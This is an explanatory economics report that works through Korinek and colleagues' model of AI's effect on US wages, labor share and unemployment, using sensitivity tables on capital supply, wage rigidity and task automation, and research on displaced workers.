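Anthropic's scenario explorer lists both automation and the higher price of capital as reasons capital's share grows, but it does not give the contribution of each. These contributions can be calculated from the paper, in which Korinek and colleagues reran the substantial and extreme scenarios with different capital supply elasticities and left every other input unchanged. When the supply of capital is unlimited, its rental price does not rise, so capital's share changes only because of the transfer of tasks and the change in spending on them.

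| Substantial scenario, 2030 | *ε* = 1 | *ε* = 3 (main version) | *ε* = 6 | Unlimited capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, relative to the no-AI path | +6.4% | +8.3% | +9.1% | +10.0% |
| Average wage, relative to the no-AI path | −1.6% | +2.1% | +3.7% | +5.6% |
| Net return to capital | 7.6% | 7.0% | 6.8% | 6.5% |
| Capital stock, relative to the no-AI path | +9.3% | +13.8% | +15.7% | +18.2% |
| Labor share | 55.1% | 56.1% | 56.5% | 57.0% |
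| Labor income, if no-AI GDP is 100 | 58.6 | 60.8 | 61.6 | 62.7 |

| Extreme scenario, 2030 | *ε* = 1 | *ε* = 3 (main version) | *ε* = 6 | Unlimited capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, relative to the no-AI path | +21.3% | +32.4% | +37.2% | +43.3% |
| Average wage, relative to the no-AI path | −9.2% | +9.7% | +18.3% | +30.1% |
| Net return to capital | 10.3% | 8.3% | 7.5% | 6.5% |
| Capital stock, relative to the no-AI path | +33.5% | +56.3% | +67.1% | +82.2% |
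| Labor share | 41.2% | 45.2% | 46.9% | 49.1% |
| Labor income, if no-AI GDP is 100 | 50.0 | 59.8 | 64.3 | 70.4 |

The last row of each table is the labor share multiplied by GDP, and it compares with 60 on the no-AI path.

Even with unlimited capital, the labor share falls by 3.0 points in the substantial scenario and 10.9 points in the extreme one, about three quarters of the full falls of 3.9 and 14.8 points. With unlimited capital, the average wage would rise by 5.6 percent in the substantial scenario and 30.1 percent in the extreme one, compared with 2.1 and 9.7 percent in the main version. Scarce capital therefore removes about two thirds of the potential wage gain in both scenarios.

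A short calculation reproduces the labor shares in the substantial scenario. Out of every $100 of spending before AI, $60 pays for human work and $40 for work that capital does. AI automates 9 percent of the human work, which is worth $5.40, and does it at a lower price, which reduces spending on it by a fifth, to $4.31. New human tasks worth a quarter of the automated work, or $1.35, replace tasks that capital used to perform. Capital then receives 40 + 4.31 − 1.35 = $42.96, which leaves a labor share of 57.0 percent. If the rental price of capital then rises by 4.6 percent, spending on capital's tasks grows by half that percentage, to $43.94, and the labor share falls to 56.1 percent.

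Why owners' income rises as the labor share falls depends on whether capital is scarce or unlimited. When capital is scarce, part of the additional income is a higher return on machines and buildings that already existed, which their owners receive without investing more. When capital is unlimited, owners earn the same 6.5 percent on each dollar as they would without AI, and their total income rises only because they have invested in 18 percent more capital in the substantial scenario and 82 percent more in the extreme one. With unlimited capital, workers receive about a quarter of the GDP that AI adds in either scenario, compared with 10 percent and 1 percent in the main version.

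At an elasticity of 1, the average wage falls below the no-AI path in both scenarios. In the substantial scenario it is only 1.6 percent lower, so it still rises about 4 percent after inflation between mid-2026 and 2030. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 21.3 percent higher than without AI, but total labor income falls by a sixth and the average wage is 9.2 percent below the no-AI path, which leaves it almost 4 percent below its mid-2026 level after inflation.

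These reruns matter because the elasticity is an assumed value that is the same in every scenario. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that 3 is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They also note that their model omits the usual link between growth and the return savers require, and that including it could raise the return to capital substantially. Both points suggest that the main version may be too favorable to wages.

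### When the average wage falls

Combining the equations for the wage and the rental price shows how elastic the supply of capital must be for AI to raise the average wage. The wage rises only if *ε* is greater than

*ε*\* ≈ (1/*s*) × { (1 − *s*) − *σ* + *ψ* × [(1 − *ρ*)/*a* − (1 − *σ*)] }.

The most important part is (1 − *ρ*)/*a*, the loss of human tasks divided by the saving on each use of AI. A high automation share, few new tasks and small savings all raise the threshold. Neither the range of tasks AI can affect (*m*) nor how widely people use it (*d*) appears in the formula. To first order, wider use makes the change in wages larger without altering its direction.

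The threshold *ε*\* is about 0.8 in the modest scenario, 1.3 in the substantial one and 0.96 in the extreme one. The main version sets *ε* to 3, which is above all three. Workers therefore keep a fraction (*ε* − *ε*\*)/(*ε* + *σ*/*s*) of the wage gain they would have had with unlimited capital. In the substantial scenario, this is about 45 percent.

For the extreme scenario, this formula gives the wrong answer at an elasticity of 1. The average wage should rise slightly, because 1 is just above the formula's threshold of 0.96, but in the full model it is 9.2 percent lower. Unemployment does not explain the error, because even with full employment, the paper's exact equations give a threshold of about 1.7 in the substantial scenario and 2.1 in the extreme one. The extreme scenario therefore does in fact need the more elastic supply. When the amounts are this large, the direction of the wage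 change does depend on how widely people use AI. The main version's elasticity of 3 is still above both thresholds, but by a much smaller margin than the approximation suggests.

If capital is unlimited, the average wage cannot fall, a result the paper credits to the economists Caselli and Manning. But the average can rise while one group's pay falls, as knowledge workers' pay does in the extreme scenario.

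### "So-so" automation

Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for automation that is only slightly better than the workers it replaces. Such automation can be worse for pay than automation that is much better. They separate automation's effect on labor demand into a displacement effect, the loss of tasks, and a productivity effect, the extra demand for remaining human work as production becomes cheaper. Displacement occurs in full even if the cost saving is tiny, but the productivity effect is proportional to the saving. Their example is automated customer service, which replaced human representatives but is unlikely to have raised productivity much, because people generally consider it low in quality.

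The Anthropic model shows the same pattern when only the gain per use differs from the substantial scenario. The figures below come from solving the exact equations with full employment and without AI's small effect on research, which is why the middle row shows a wage gain of 1.7 percent instead of 1.9.

| Gain per use (*a*) | Cost saving on each AI instance | Rise in the rental price | Labor share | Average wage, relative to the no-AI path |
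|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | 4.4% | 55.3% | −2.1% |
| 0.45 | 36% | 4.6% | 56.1% | +1.7% |
| 0.80 | 55% | 4.7% | 56.7% | +5.1% |

The labor share differs by less than 1.5 percentage points across the three rows, but the change in the average wage ranges from a loss of 2.1 percent to a gain of 5.1 percent. The rental price of capital rises by almost the same amount in every row, because AI takes over the same number of tasks and firms need capital for all of them. When the saving is small, the productivity gain is too small to offset the higher price of capital, so wages fall.

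The size of the saving also depends on how much the replaced workers earned. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that automation brings larger productivity gains where labor is scarce and wages are high, and smaller gains where firms replace cheap labor. They suggest this may be why automation appears to have had better effects in Germany, Japan and South Korea, which adopted it as their workforces aged, than in the United States. The Anthropic model omits this connection because it takes the gain per use as an input.

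Moll and colleagues simulate a similar historical case. They assume that automation raised capital's share of US income from 34.5 to 43 percent between 1980 and 2014 and cut the cost of the automated tasks by 30 percent. This raises total factor productivity by only 2.5 percent. Output grows by 11 percent and the return to wealth rises from 6.5 to 7.2 percent, but the average wage is 3 percent lower in 2020, and 1 percent lower in the long run, than it would have been without the automation. The supply of capital in this simulation is about as responsive as in the Anthropic model with an elasticity of 6. So even a fairly elastic supply of capital does not protect wages when automation shifts a lot of income to capital but raises productivity only slightly.

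Korinek and colleagues give an example of so-so automation in a footnote. They keep the substantial scenario's assumptions about AI's reach, use and gain per use, but take the 90 percent automation share, the absence of new tasks and the difficult job search from the extreme scenario. They also lower the capital supply elasticity to 1.

| Result in 2030, if no-AI GDP is 100 | No AI | Substantial scenario | So-so case |
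|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 100 | 108.3 | 107.2 |
| Labor income | 60 | 60.8 | 55.7 |
| Capital income | 40 | 47.5 | 51.5 |
| Labor share | 60% | 56.1% | 52.0% |

GDP is only about one percentage point lower than in the substantial scenario, but workers as a group lose 4.3 percent of no-AI GDP instead of gaining a little. Owners of capital receive the whole increase in GDP plus the income that workers lose. To keep knowledge workers' income at its no-AI level, the government would have to transfer 84 percent of the additional GDP to them, or about 6 percent of no-AI GDP. In the extreme scenario, the transfer would be larger, at about 9 percent of GDP, but less than two fifths of the additional GDP.

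The label "so-so" fits this example only loosely, because AI still cuts the cost of each instance by 36 percent. Workers lose because AI automates almost everything it affects and creates no new work, and because little additional capital is available. A more elastic supply of capital would help them, but not by much. At the main version's elasticity of 3, the exact full-employment equations put the average wage almost exactly where it would be without AI.

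## Why knowledge workers' pay stalls while other pay rises

In the Anthropic model, AI raises the pay of people whose tasks it does not affect. Pay in construction, care support, transport and the other unexposed occupations ends the substantial scenario 5.9 percent above the no-AI path, while knowledge workers' pay ends 0.3 percent below it. As knowledge work gets cheaper, demand rises for everything that goes with it, but knowledge workers cannot change occupation fast enough to meet that demand. The resulting shortage of workers in unexposed occupations raises pay there, while the surplus of knowledge workers keeps their pay from rising.

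### Why the other occupations need more people

Anthropic's scenario explorer uses construction as an example. If AI speeds up designs and permits, developers start more projects, and every project still needs a crew. Tasks are poor substitutes for one another in the model (*σ* is 0.5), so extra design work is of little use without extra building work. Korinek and colleagues express the number of people the other occupations need, *ℓ*, as

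Δ ln *ℓ* = Δ ln(*Y*/*L*) − *σ* × Δ ln *w*.

Demand for workers in the other occupations rises in proportion to output, minus an adjustment because higher wages make their work more expensive. AI has not made these workers more productive, so employers can meet the extra demand only by hiring. If people could move freely between occupations, output per worker in the substantial scenario would be about 8.5 log points above the no-AI path, and the wage would be 1.7 log points above it. Employment in the other occupations would then have to rise by 8.5 − 0.5 × 1.7, or about 7.6 log points, which is 7.9 percent.

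AI does not change the size of the labor force, so these people have to come from knowledge work. Because knowledge work is the larger group, it would lose only 4.8 percent of its workers, which is about 3 of every 100 workers in the economy.

The same number can be worked out from the side of knowledge work, where two forces release people:

Δ ln *ℓ* ≈ (1 − *ρ*)*ψmd* + (1 − *σ*)(1 − *ψ*)*mda*.

The first term, net displacement, is the same transfer of tasks that lowers the labor share. The second is labor saved by augmentation. Suppose lawyers used to do 10 contract reviews by hand, and AI now cuts the labor in each by 36 percent. At the lower price, clients order about 12.5 reviews, which take as much labor as 8 did before. The extra orders use nearly half of the labor saved, and the rest is no longer needed.

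| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net displacement, in logs × 100 | 1.0 | 6.75 | 27.0 |
| Labor saved by augmentation, in logs × 100 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Extra workers the other occupations need by 2030 (exact equations) | 1.3% | 7.9% | 38.9% |
| Knowledge workers who would have to move | 0.8% | 4.8% | 23.4% |
| Extra workers the other occupations actually have by 2030 | 1% | 5% | 14% |

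The last row follows from the published figures for GDP and the other workers' wage. In the extreme scenario, the other occupations have gained little more than a third of the people they need. The supply of capital changes what everyone earns but not how many people have to move, because the exact equation for that number does not include it.

Other research supports the direction of this shift. Liu et al. (2025) expect AI to move relative demand toward occupations whose workers have less education and lower wages, reversing the pattern of the past two centuries. In *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023) matched patents to job descriptions and to US earnings records for 1978 to 2016. They found that when new technology raised productivity in an industry, workers there whose tasks it did not affect earned more.

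The augmentation term is more doubtful. Using patent data, Kogan and colleagues found that technologies that complement workers raised employment in the jobs they affected, but in the model augmentation releases workers. The model would match their result if *σ* were above 1, because cheaper work would attract enough new customers to require more staff. But the patent study compares one occupation in one industry with another, and customers can switch between narrow categories more easily than a whole economy can switch between kinds of work, so its result is compatible with a *σ* of 0.5 for the economy. Some economists who reviewed Anthropic's draft also questioned whether exposed occupations will shrink at all.

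### How a displaced software engineer finds work

The model runs month by month. Suppose AI takes over much of the programming at a software company, which then wants fewer engineers at the current salary. The company first stops replacing engineers who quit. In normal times, about 0.63 percent of knowledge workers quit each month. If the company still has too many engineers, it lays off the surplus.

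A laid-off engineer looks for work in both groups of occupations at once. The engineer counts as one full searcher in knowledge work. Because many skills do not transfer, the search discount reduces this in the other occupations to 0.17 of a searcher in the modest scenario, 0.08 in the substantial one and 0.04 in the extreme one.

Hiring in each group depends on the number of searchers and the number of openings. Employers in shrinking knowledge occupations advertise only the vacated jobs they still want to fill. Employers in growing occupations advertise to replace people who quit and to fill a tenth, a quarter or half of their missing positions each month, depending on the scenario. An engineer hired into a growing occupation joins that group and earns its wage.

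In the paper, an unemployed knowledge worker in normal times has about an 18 percent chance each month of finding another knowledge job and about a 4 percent chance of finding a job in the other group. The chance of changing groups can rise as the other occupations advertise more jobs, but however many openings there are, a full searcher has at most a 76 percent chance of being hired in a month. Multiplying this by the search discount caps the engineer's monthly chance of changing groups at 13 percent in the modest scenario, 6 percent in the substantial one and 3 percent in the extreme one.

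At 3 percent a month, a worker who could find a job only in the other group would search for more than two and a half years on average. The extreme scenario's fast advertising cannot shorten that search further. This limit explains much of the 17.9 percent unemployment among knowledge workers in that scenario.

Korinek and colleagues estimated the 0.17 from the Current Population Survey for 2010 to 2019, in which 19 percent of unemployed knowledge workers who found a job found it in the other group. That share was 28 percent among sales and office workers but only 10 percent among managers and professionals, who include software engineers. A discount fitted to managers and professionals alone would be about 0.09, so the substantial scenario's 0.08 is close to what they already face in normal times. The 0.04 is based on the plausible idea that changing occupation gets harder when many people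 try it at once, not on data.

In the substantial scenario, the explorer shows 622 of every 1,000 workers in knowledge work in 2026. By 2030, 597 of them are still in knowledge work, 18 have moved to the other group and 7 still need to move.

### Why there are two wages

If changing occupation were quick and free, workers would move to the better-paid group until both groups earned the same. In the extreme scenario, solving the exact equations with full employment puts that common wage about 7 percent above the no-AI path. Because people move slowly, the model instead puts knowledge workers' wage 11.5 percent below that path and everyone else's 33.6 percent above it.

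The gap is wide because employers cannot easily substitute one kind of work for another. With *σ* at 0.5 and output unchanged, a 1 percent shortage of workers raises their pay by about 2 percent, and a 1 percent surplus lowers the wage at which employers would hire everyone by about the same amount.

Two simplifications in the model probably make the gap too large. First, people quit more often when jobs are easy to find, but not because another occupation pays better. Second, new entrants to the labor force join the two groups in proportion to their size, so a student in 2028 is no more likely to train as an electrician because electricians' pay has jumped. Korinek and colleagues note that much of the historical movement between occupations came from people entering and leaving the labor force. Retraining and new graduates would close part of a gap this size over three or four years, but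 not all of it.

### Lower pay or fewer jobs

Slow movement leaves too many people in knowledge work. Their pay could fall until employers wanted to keep them all, or it could stay up while some of them lost their jobs. The model allows some of each. Each month, knowledge workers' pay moves part of the way toward the wage that would employ everyone still attached to knowledge work:

*w*_C/*w* = (previous month's *w*_C/*w*)^*x* × (*w*_E/*w*)^(1 − *x*), with *x* = *ξ*^(1/12).

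Here *w*_C is the wage knowledge workers earn, *w*_E is the wage at which all of them would be employed, and *w* is the common wage that everyone would earn with free movement. The wage rigidity *ξ* is the fraction of the gap between *w*_C and *w*_E that remains after a year. At the main version's value of 0.5, half the gap closes each year, measured in logs. Suppose the common wage is $60,000, but employers would keep every knowledge worker only at $48,000. Knowledge workers would earn about $53,700 after one year and about $50,800 after two. In the meantime, firms lay off the workers they would not employ at the higher wage. As AI spreads, *w*_E keeps falling, so actual pay stays above it.

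There is no agreed value for *ξ*. Employers usually reset base pay about once a year and rarely cut it in dollar terms, which suggests a value near 0.9 for people who keep their jobs. Pay for new hires follows productivity almost one for one, which suggests a much lower value. Korinek and colleagues chose 0.5 because they expect pay to adjust faster after a large, visible and permanent shock. They point out that pay cuts became common in 2009 and 2020 and that real wages fell by several percent during the inflation of 2021 to 2023. The inflation example is weak support because inflation reduced real pay across the economy, while *ξ* describes how fast one group's pay falls relative to the common wage.

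They also reran the extreme scenario with other values and left everything else unchanged.

| Extreme scenario, 2030 | *ξ* = 0 (fully flexible) | *ξ* = 0.5 (main version) | *ξ* = 0.75 | *ξ* = 0.9 (very sticky) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge workers' wage, relative to the no-AI path | −42.2% | −11.5% | −2.9% | +2.8% |
| All other workers' wage, relative to the no-AI path | +70.1% | +33.6% | +25.8% | +21.1% |
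| Unemployment, knowledge workers | 2.6% | 17.9% | 21.7% | 24.0% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.1% | 11.9% | 13.9% | 15.2% |
| Knowledge workers' jobs, change since mid-2026 | −1.3% | −21.5% | −25.9% | −28.5% |
| Knowledge workers' wage bill, relative to the no-AI path | about −43% | −31% | about −28% | about −27% |
| GDP, relative to the no-AI path | +36.6% | +32.4% | +30.5% | +29.2% |

The paper gives the wage bill only for the main version. The other three values come from multiplying the wage by the number of jobs.

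AI is equally capable and widespread in all four columns. With fully flexible pay, almost every knowledge worker keeps a job, but real pay is about 39 percent lower than in mid-2026. With very sticky pay, nearly one knowledge worker in four is unemployed, but those who still have jobs earn about 9 percent more than in mid-2026, so wages alone would suggest a normal raise.

"Stagnant wages" are therefore only one form that the loss can take, and the form depends on how sticky pay is, which nobody has measured well. The group's wage bill falls by 27 percent with very sticky pay and by 43 percent with flexible pay. The fall is smaller with sticky pay because demand for knowledge workers is inelastic, so keeping their pay up reduces employment by a smaller percentage than it raises pay. But the loss then falls mostly on people without work, and the economy produces less.

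In the substantial scenario, the choice of *ξ* matters much less.

| Substantial scenario, 2030 | *ξ* = 0.5 (main version) | *ξ* = 0.75 | *ξ* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge workers' wage, relative to the no-AI path | −0.3% | +0.7% | +1.4% |
| All other workers' wage, relative to the no-AI path | +5.9% | +4.5% | +3.7% |
| Unemployment, knowledge workers | 4.5% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Knowledge workers' jobs, change since mid-2026 | −3.9% | −4.6% | −5.0% |
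| GDP, relative to the no-AI path | +8.3% | +7.9% | +7.7% |

In the published result, knowledge workers' pay ends 0.3 percent below the no-AI path, but with a different value of *ξ* it could end slightly above. The more robust finding is that their pay gains little from AI while the number of jobs shrinks by 4 or 5 percent. Korinek and colleagues did not publish a run of this scenario with fully flexible pay, which would show a larger pay loss and fewer layoffs.

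### What people earn after they move

In the scenarios, a displaced knowledge worker who finds a job outside knowledge work immediately earns the same as everyone there. In the extreme scenario, an engineer who became an electrician would earn about 50 percent more than former colleagues who stayed in knowledge work. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption leaves out the pay people lose when they lose their seniority and occupation-specific skills. Research on displaced workers shows that these losses are often large.

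The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) covers 3.3 million people who lost a job between 2023 and 2025, for any reason, after holding it for at least three years. In January 2026, 66.1 percent of them were working again, 18.3 percent were unemployed and 15.7 percent had left the labor force, an outcome the model does not include. Among those who went from one full-time job to another, about 49 percent earned at least as much as before, down from about 62 percent in the survey two years earlier.

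Workers who lose a job tend to lose the most pay if they change occupation. Huckfeldt (2021), in *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions*, studied 24,920 US workers who lost a full-time job between the early 1980s and 2018 and found another. Outside recessions, weekly earnings fell by roughly 4 to 6 percent for those who returned to the same occupation and by 10 to 11 percent for those who switched. In separate data that followed people for longer, those who stayed in their occupation recovered within four years, but those who switched still earned markedly less after ten. Almost all of the extra loss came from people who moved to lower-paying occupations. Such moves were more common in recessions, when employers hire more selectively, which suggests they would also be more common in a scenario with 11.9 percent unemployment.

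Lost skills are a large part of the explanation. Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2020), in *Sources of displaced workers' long-term earnings losses*, found that people displaced in the Great Recession lost income mainly because their hourly pay fell and recovered slowly, if at all. They attribute most of this to the loss of specific skills or of a job that suited the worker well. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, attribute 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. New jobs in a worker's old occupation require new skills, and people without them move to lower-paying occupations that still use their existing skills.

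Korinek and colleagues cite losses of 10 to 20 percent for displaced workers who find new jobs. In the substantial scenario, a 15 percent loss would leave movers earning about 10 percent less than on the no-AI path, instead of 5.9 percent more, and worse off than the knowledge workers who kept their jobs. The average wage would fall by about 0.3 percentage points, because fewer than 2 percent of all workers have moved. In the extreme scenario, pay in the other group rises so much that movers would still earn about 14 percent more than on the no-AI path.

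Workers may also never reach the growing occupations. In *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap*, Song, Brand and colleagues (2026) found that US workers in shrinking, AI-exposed occupations were 5.2 times more likely to move to another shrinking occupation than to a growing one. For nearly 70 percent, the move was sideways or downward. These findings support the model's low search discounts but not the raise that workers in the model get when they move.

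Past occupational declines did more moderate damage on average. In *Declining Occupations and Career Outcomes in the United States*, Barth, Hoen and colleagues (2026) followed more than 2.4 million workers from 2000 to 2020. Those who started in an occupation that later shrank by at least a quarter earned about 5 percent less in total, although they worked slightly more. In the extreme scenario, all of knowledge work shrinks by almost a quarter in three and a half years. Workers would have less time to adjust and fewer similar occupations to move to, so they would probably lose more than 5 percent.

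### Differences within knowledge work

The model's other strong assumption is that all knowledge workers earn the same wage. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that automation can raise pay in one exposed occupation and lower it in another, depending on which tasks it removes. In their model, every job combines expert tasks, which need training, with simpler ones that almost anyone can do. If automation removes the simpler tasks, the remaining job is more specialized, so fewer people qualify for it and pay rises. If automation removes the expert tasks, more people can do the remaining job, so employment rises and pay falls.

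Their main example is two kinds of clerk, both of whom lost routine tasks to computers.

| | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Accounting clerks lost their basic bookkeeping tasks but kept the problem-solving, and their pay rose by 39 percent while their numbers fell by almost a third. Inventory clerks lost the tasks that needed the most knowledge, such as computing prices, and were left with counting and stocking. Their pay fell by 13 percent, and their numbers nearly tripled.

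Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 US occupations. They measured how much expertise a task requires by how rare and specialized the words in its description are, and compared job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks had disappeared or been added. Pay rose and employment fell in occupations that lost simple tasks or gained expert ones. Separately, occupations that had fewer tasks overall shrank, as they do in the Anthropic model, but their wages did not fall. Counting automated tasks is therefore not enough to predict an occupation's pay. This does not directly contradict the model, because people have time to change occupation over four decades, and in the model, too, the two wages eventually become equal.

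Software engineers' pay could rise or fall. If AI writes routine code and leaves system design and difficult bugs to people, there may be fewer engineers, but with higher pay. If it does the difficult parts and leaves people to check the results, more people could do the job and its pay would fall.

Technology can also affect new and experienced workers in the same occupation differently. Kogan and colleagues found that labor-saving technology reduced exposed workers' earnings at all ages and in both office and manual jobs. Technology that complemented workers raised new entrants' earnings but lowered those of existing workers, especially older and better-paid office workers whose skills were specific to the previous technology. In the Anthropic model, by contrast, augmentation cannot raise a newcomer's wage while lowering a veteran's in the same job, because both earn the group's single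 wage.

Allowing for differences in skill can even reverse who gains. In the Anthropic model, people outside knowledge work gain because they are scarce, and they become less scarce when a software engineer moves into their occupations. In *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026), AI also simplifies tasks, so less skilled workers can gain by competing for jobs that used to require more skill than they had. Average wages rise and wage inequality narrows in that model, whether AI progress is slow or rapid.

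## The evidence behind the model's inputs, and what the model leaves out

All of these results follow from the numbers Korinek and colleagues put into the model. They measured a few of those numbers, took others from earlier research and assumed the rest, including every value that describes AI in 2030.

| Kind | Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | Tasks AI can affect (*m*), mid-2026 | 14% | Use of Claude by occupation, late 2025 |
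| Partly measured | How widely people use it on them (*d*), mid-2026 | 10% | A judgment that draws on a Census Bureau survey of firms |
| Measured | Knowledge workers' share of jobs; normal unemployment; normal search discount | 62.4%; 3.8%; 0.17 | Current Population Survey |
| Borrowed | Elasticity across tasks (*σ*) | 0.5 | Acemoglu and Restrepo |
| Borrowed | Capital supply elasticity (*ε*) | 3 | Half the value in Moll and colleagues |
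| Borrowed | Reinstatement ratio (*ρ*), modest scenario | 0.5 | Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate for 1987–2017 |
| Assumed | Reinstatement ratio, other two scenarios | 0.25 and 0 | None |
| Assumed | *m* in 2030 | 20%, 30%, 50% | Range of ratings of what language models could do |
| Assumed | *d* in 2030 | 20%, 40%, 60% | Between the fast spread of chatbots and the slow spread of older technologies |
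| Assumed | Gain per use (*a*) in 2030 | 0.30, 0.45, 0.80 | Starts from trials and reports by leading firms |
| Assumed | Automation share (*ψ*) | 50%, 75%, 90% | Low end resembles the use of Claude in 2025 |

### The measured starting point

The 14 percent comes from a research note that Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory published at Anthropic in March 2026. They scored each occupation by the share of working time spent on tasks for which people already use Claude significantly at work, with half weight for tasks where Claude only assists. The average score is 22 percent for knowledge workers and 1 percent for everyone else.

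Korinek and colleagues call the figure conservative because of the half weight and because tasks with little Claude use count as zero. The figure also covers only one of several AI assistants. Anthropic (2026) surveyed about 9,700 Claude users for its June Economic Index report, and they generally said AI could do more of their work than the score for their occupation suggests. The survey is weak evidence about the whole workforce, since roughly 30 percent of the respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4 percent of US workers.

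A bigger problem is that *m* changes meaning between 2026 and 2030. The 2026 value is based on tasks for which people already use AI, while the 2030 values are based on ratings of what language models could in principle do, which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues first circulated in 2023. Part of the rise from 14 percent to 20, 30 or 50 percent therefore comes from the change in measure. The modest scenario's 20 percent for 2030 is also at the low end of what those raters thought feasible in 2023.

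The starting value of *d* involves more judgment. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a Census Bureau survey that covers November 2025 to January 2026. It found that 18 percent of US firms, which employed 32 percent of workers, used AI in some business function. In 23 percent of firms, which employed 41 percent of workers, people used AI in their own tasks. Among adopters, 57 percent used AI in no more than three business functions.

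Korinek and colleagues needed the share of task instances in which AI is used, which is lower than the share of firms that use it, so they chose 10 percent. That figure would be right if, for example, firms with 41 percent of workers used AI in a quarter of the instances of the tasks it can affect. The Census survey does not measure how large a share of those instances involves AI.

Errors in these two starting values would hardly change the published GDP, wages or labor share for 2030, because Korinek and colleagues draw each curve through the 2026 value and a separately chosen 2030 value. If people in mid-2026 were already using AI in twice as many task instances as the paper assumes, the 2030 economy would look almost the same, but more of the change would already have happened. The starting values do affect the growth rate and unemployment along the way, and they matter for working out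 which path the economy is on.

### The borrowed values

Acemoglu and Restrepo assumed an elasticity across tasks of 0.5 based on a single estimate by Anders Humlum for three broad groups of occupations. Other published estimates range from below 1 to above 1, so the evidence for this input is limited.

Korinek and colleagues published reruns that change only the supply of capital or only wage rigidity. They changed *ψ* and *ρ* only together with other inputs, as in their example of so-so automation, and they did not vary *σ*. The table therefore uses their exact equations to show the effect of changing one input at a time in the substantial scenario, assuming full employment.

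| Substantial scenario, 2030 | Labor share | Average wage, relative to the no-AI path |
|---|---|---|
| Published inputs | 56.1% | +1.7% |
| *σ* = 0.25 | 56.1% | +1.5% |
| *σ* = 1.5 | 55.7% | +2.5% |
| *ψ* = 50% | 57.3% | +2.6% |
| *ψ* = 90% | 55.3% | +1.2% |
| *ρ* = 0 | 54.4% | +0.5% |
| *ρ* = 0.5 | 57.8% | +2.9% |
| *ρ* = 1 | 61.1% | +4.9% |

The disputed elasticity has little effect on the labor share and the average wage, but a much larger effect on the wage gap between the two groups of workers. At 0.5, a 1 percent shortage of workers raises their pay by about 2 percent, but at 1.5 it would raise it by only about two thirds of a percent. A higher elasticity would therefore shrink both the loss to knowledge workers and the gain to everyone else.

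The reinstatement ratio has the largest effect in the table. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that new tasks appeared about as fast as old ones were automated from 1947 to 1987, and about half as fast from 1987 to 2017. If AI created new work at the earlier rate, the labor share in the substantial scenario would rise slightly instead of falling by four points. The modest scenario instead uses the more recent rate, and the other two assume that AI creates less new work than any technology of the past 80 years.

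That may be right, since AI could also take over many of the new tasks, but it is a guess. The historical numbers are also uncertain, because Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred gains and losses of tasks from changes in each industry's labor share that prices could not explain, rather than counting the tasks.

For the supply of capital, Moll and colleagues use a value equivalent to an elasticity of about 6. They describe it as conservative because much of the evidence suggests that capital responds less, and it applies to a long run that takes decades to arrive. Korinek and colleagues halved it but went no lower, because much of the capital that automates knowledge work is computing power, which investors around the world finance and which takes only a year or two to build. This argument is reasonable for chips but weaker for power plants and grid connections, and the model does not distinguish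 computing power from other capital. In the paper's reruns, an elasticity of 1 is low enough to turn the average wage gain into a loss.

The gain per use starts at 0.30 to 0.45 in logs, in line with field trials and with reports from firms that use AI heavily, including Anthropic. An Anthropic estimate from conversations with Claude was about four times as large, at 1.6, which means a task takes a fifth of the usual time. Trials in which people work alongside AI are evidence about augmentation, but Korinek and colleagues apply the same saving to work that AI does alone, for which they have much less evidence.

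### The automation share

The model's split between automation and augmentation is based on how people talk to Claude. Anthropic sorts conversations into five types and treats two of them as automation. In one, the user hands over a whole task, such as translating a document. In the other, the user only responds to the result, for instance by asking for a more casual version of an email. The other three types, which count as augmentation, are learning, checking one's own work and developing something with Claude.

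In its September 2025 Economic Index report, Anthropic classified about 50 percent of use on Claude.ai, its chat service, as automation. The figure was 77 percent for business use through the API, which lets a company's own software call Claude. Korinek and colleagues' values of 50 and 75 percent roughly match these figures. Their 90 percent value is for a future in which most use is by agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

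Newer figures do not show automation moving toward 90 percent. According to the trade outlet PPC Land, augmentation on Claude.ai rose from 52 percent of conversations in November 2025 to 53 percent in February 2026, so automation accounted for at most 47 percent in February. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its March report, *Learning curves*, that automation in API traffic "decreased sharply" over the same three months.

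That drop may be weak evidence of how companies work. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had grown to a large share of API traffic. It splits a job into many small calls, which Anthropic's system labels as separate tasks, and PPC Land attributes the drop to this kind of change in classification.

The June report is the newest in the series, and Anthropic's Index dashboard gives 26 June 2026 as its last update. The report doesn't include an overall automation share, but it compares Claude's autonomy in different products on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code scores 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork (Anthropic's agent for office work). About two thirds of the difference comes from people delegating more of the same kind of task. A typical blog post takes 13 rounds in chat or Cowork, but a single human prompt in Claude Code. If work keeps moving to agents, the automation share should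 rise even if nobody changes how they chat.

In the survey that Bonney and colleagues analyzed, 66 percent of AI-using firms said they used AI only to augment tasks, and just 2 percent of firms had reduced employment because of AI. These are shares of firms, not of total AI use, so the third that automate some tasks may account for a large part of that use.

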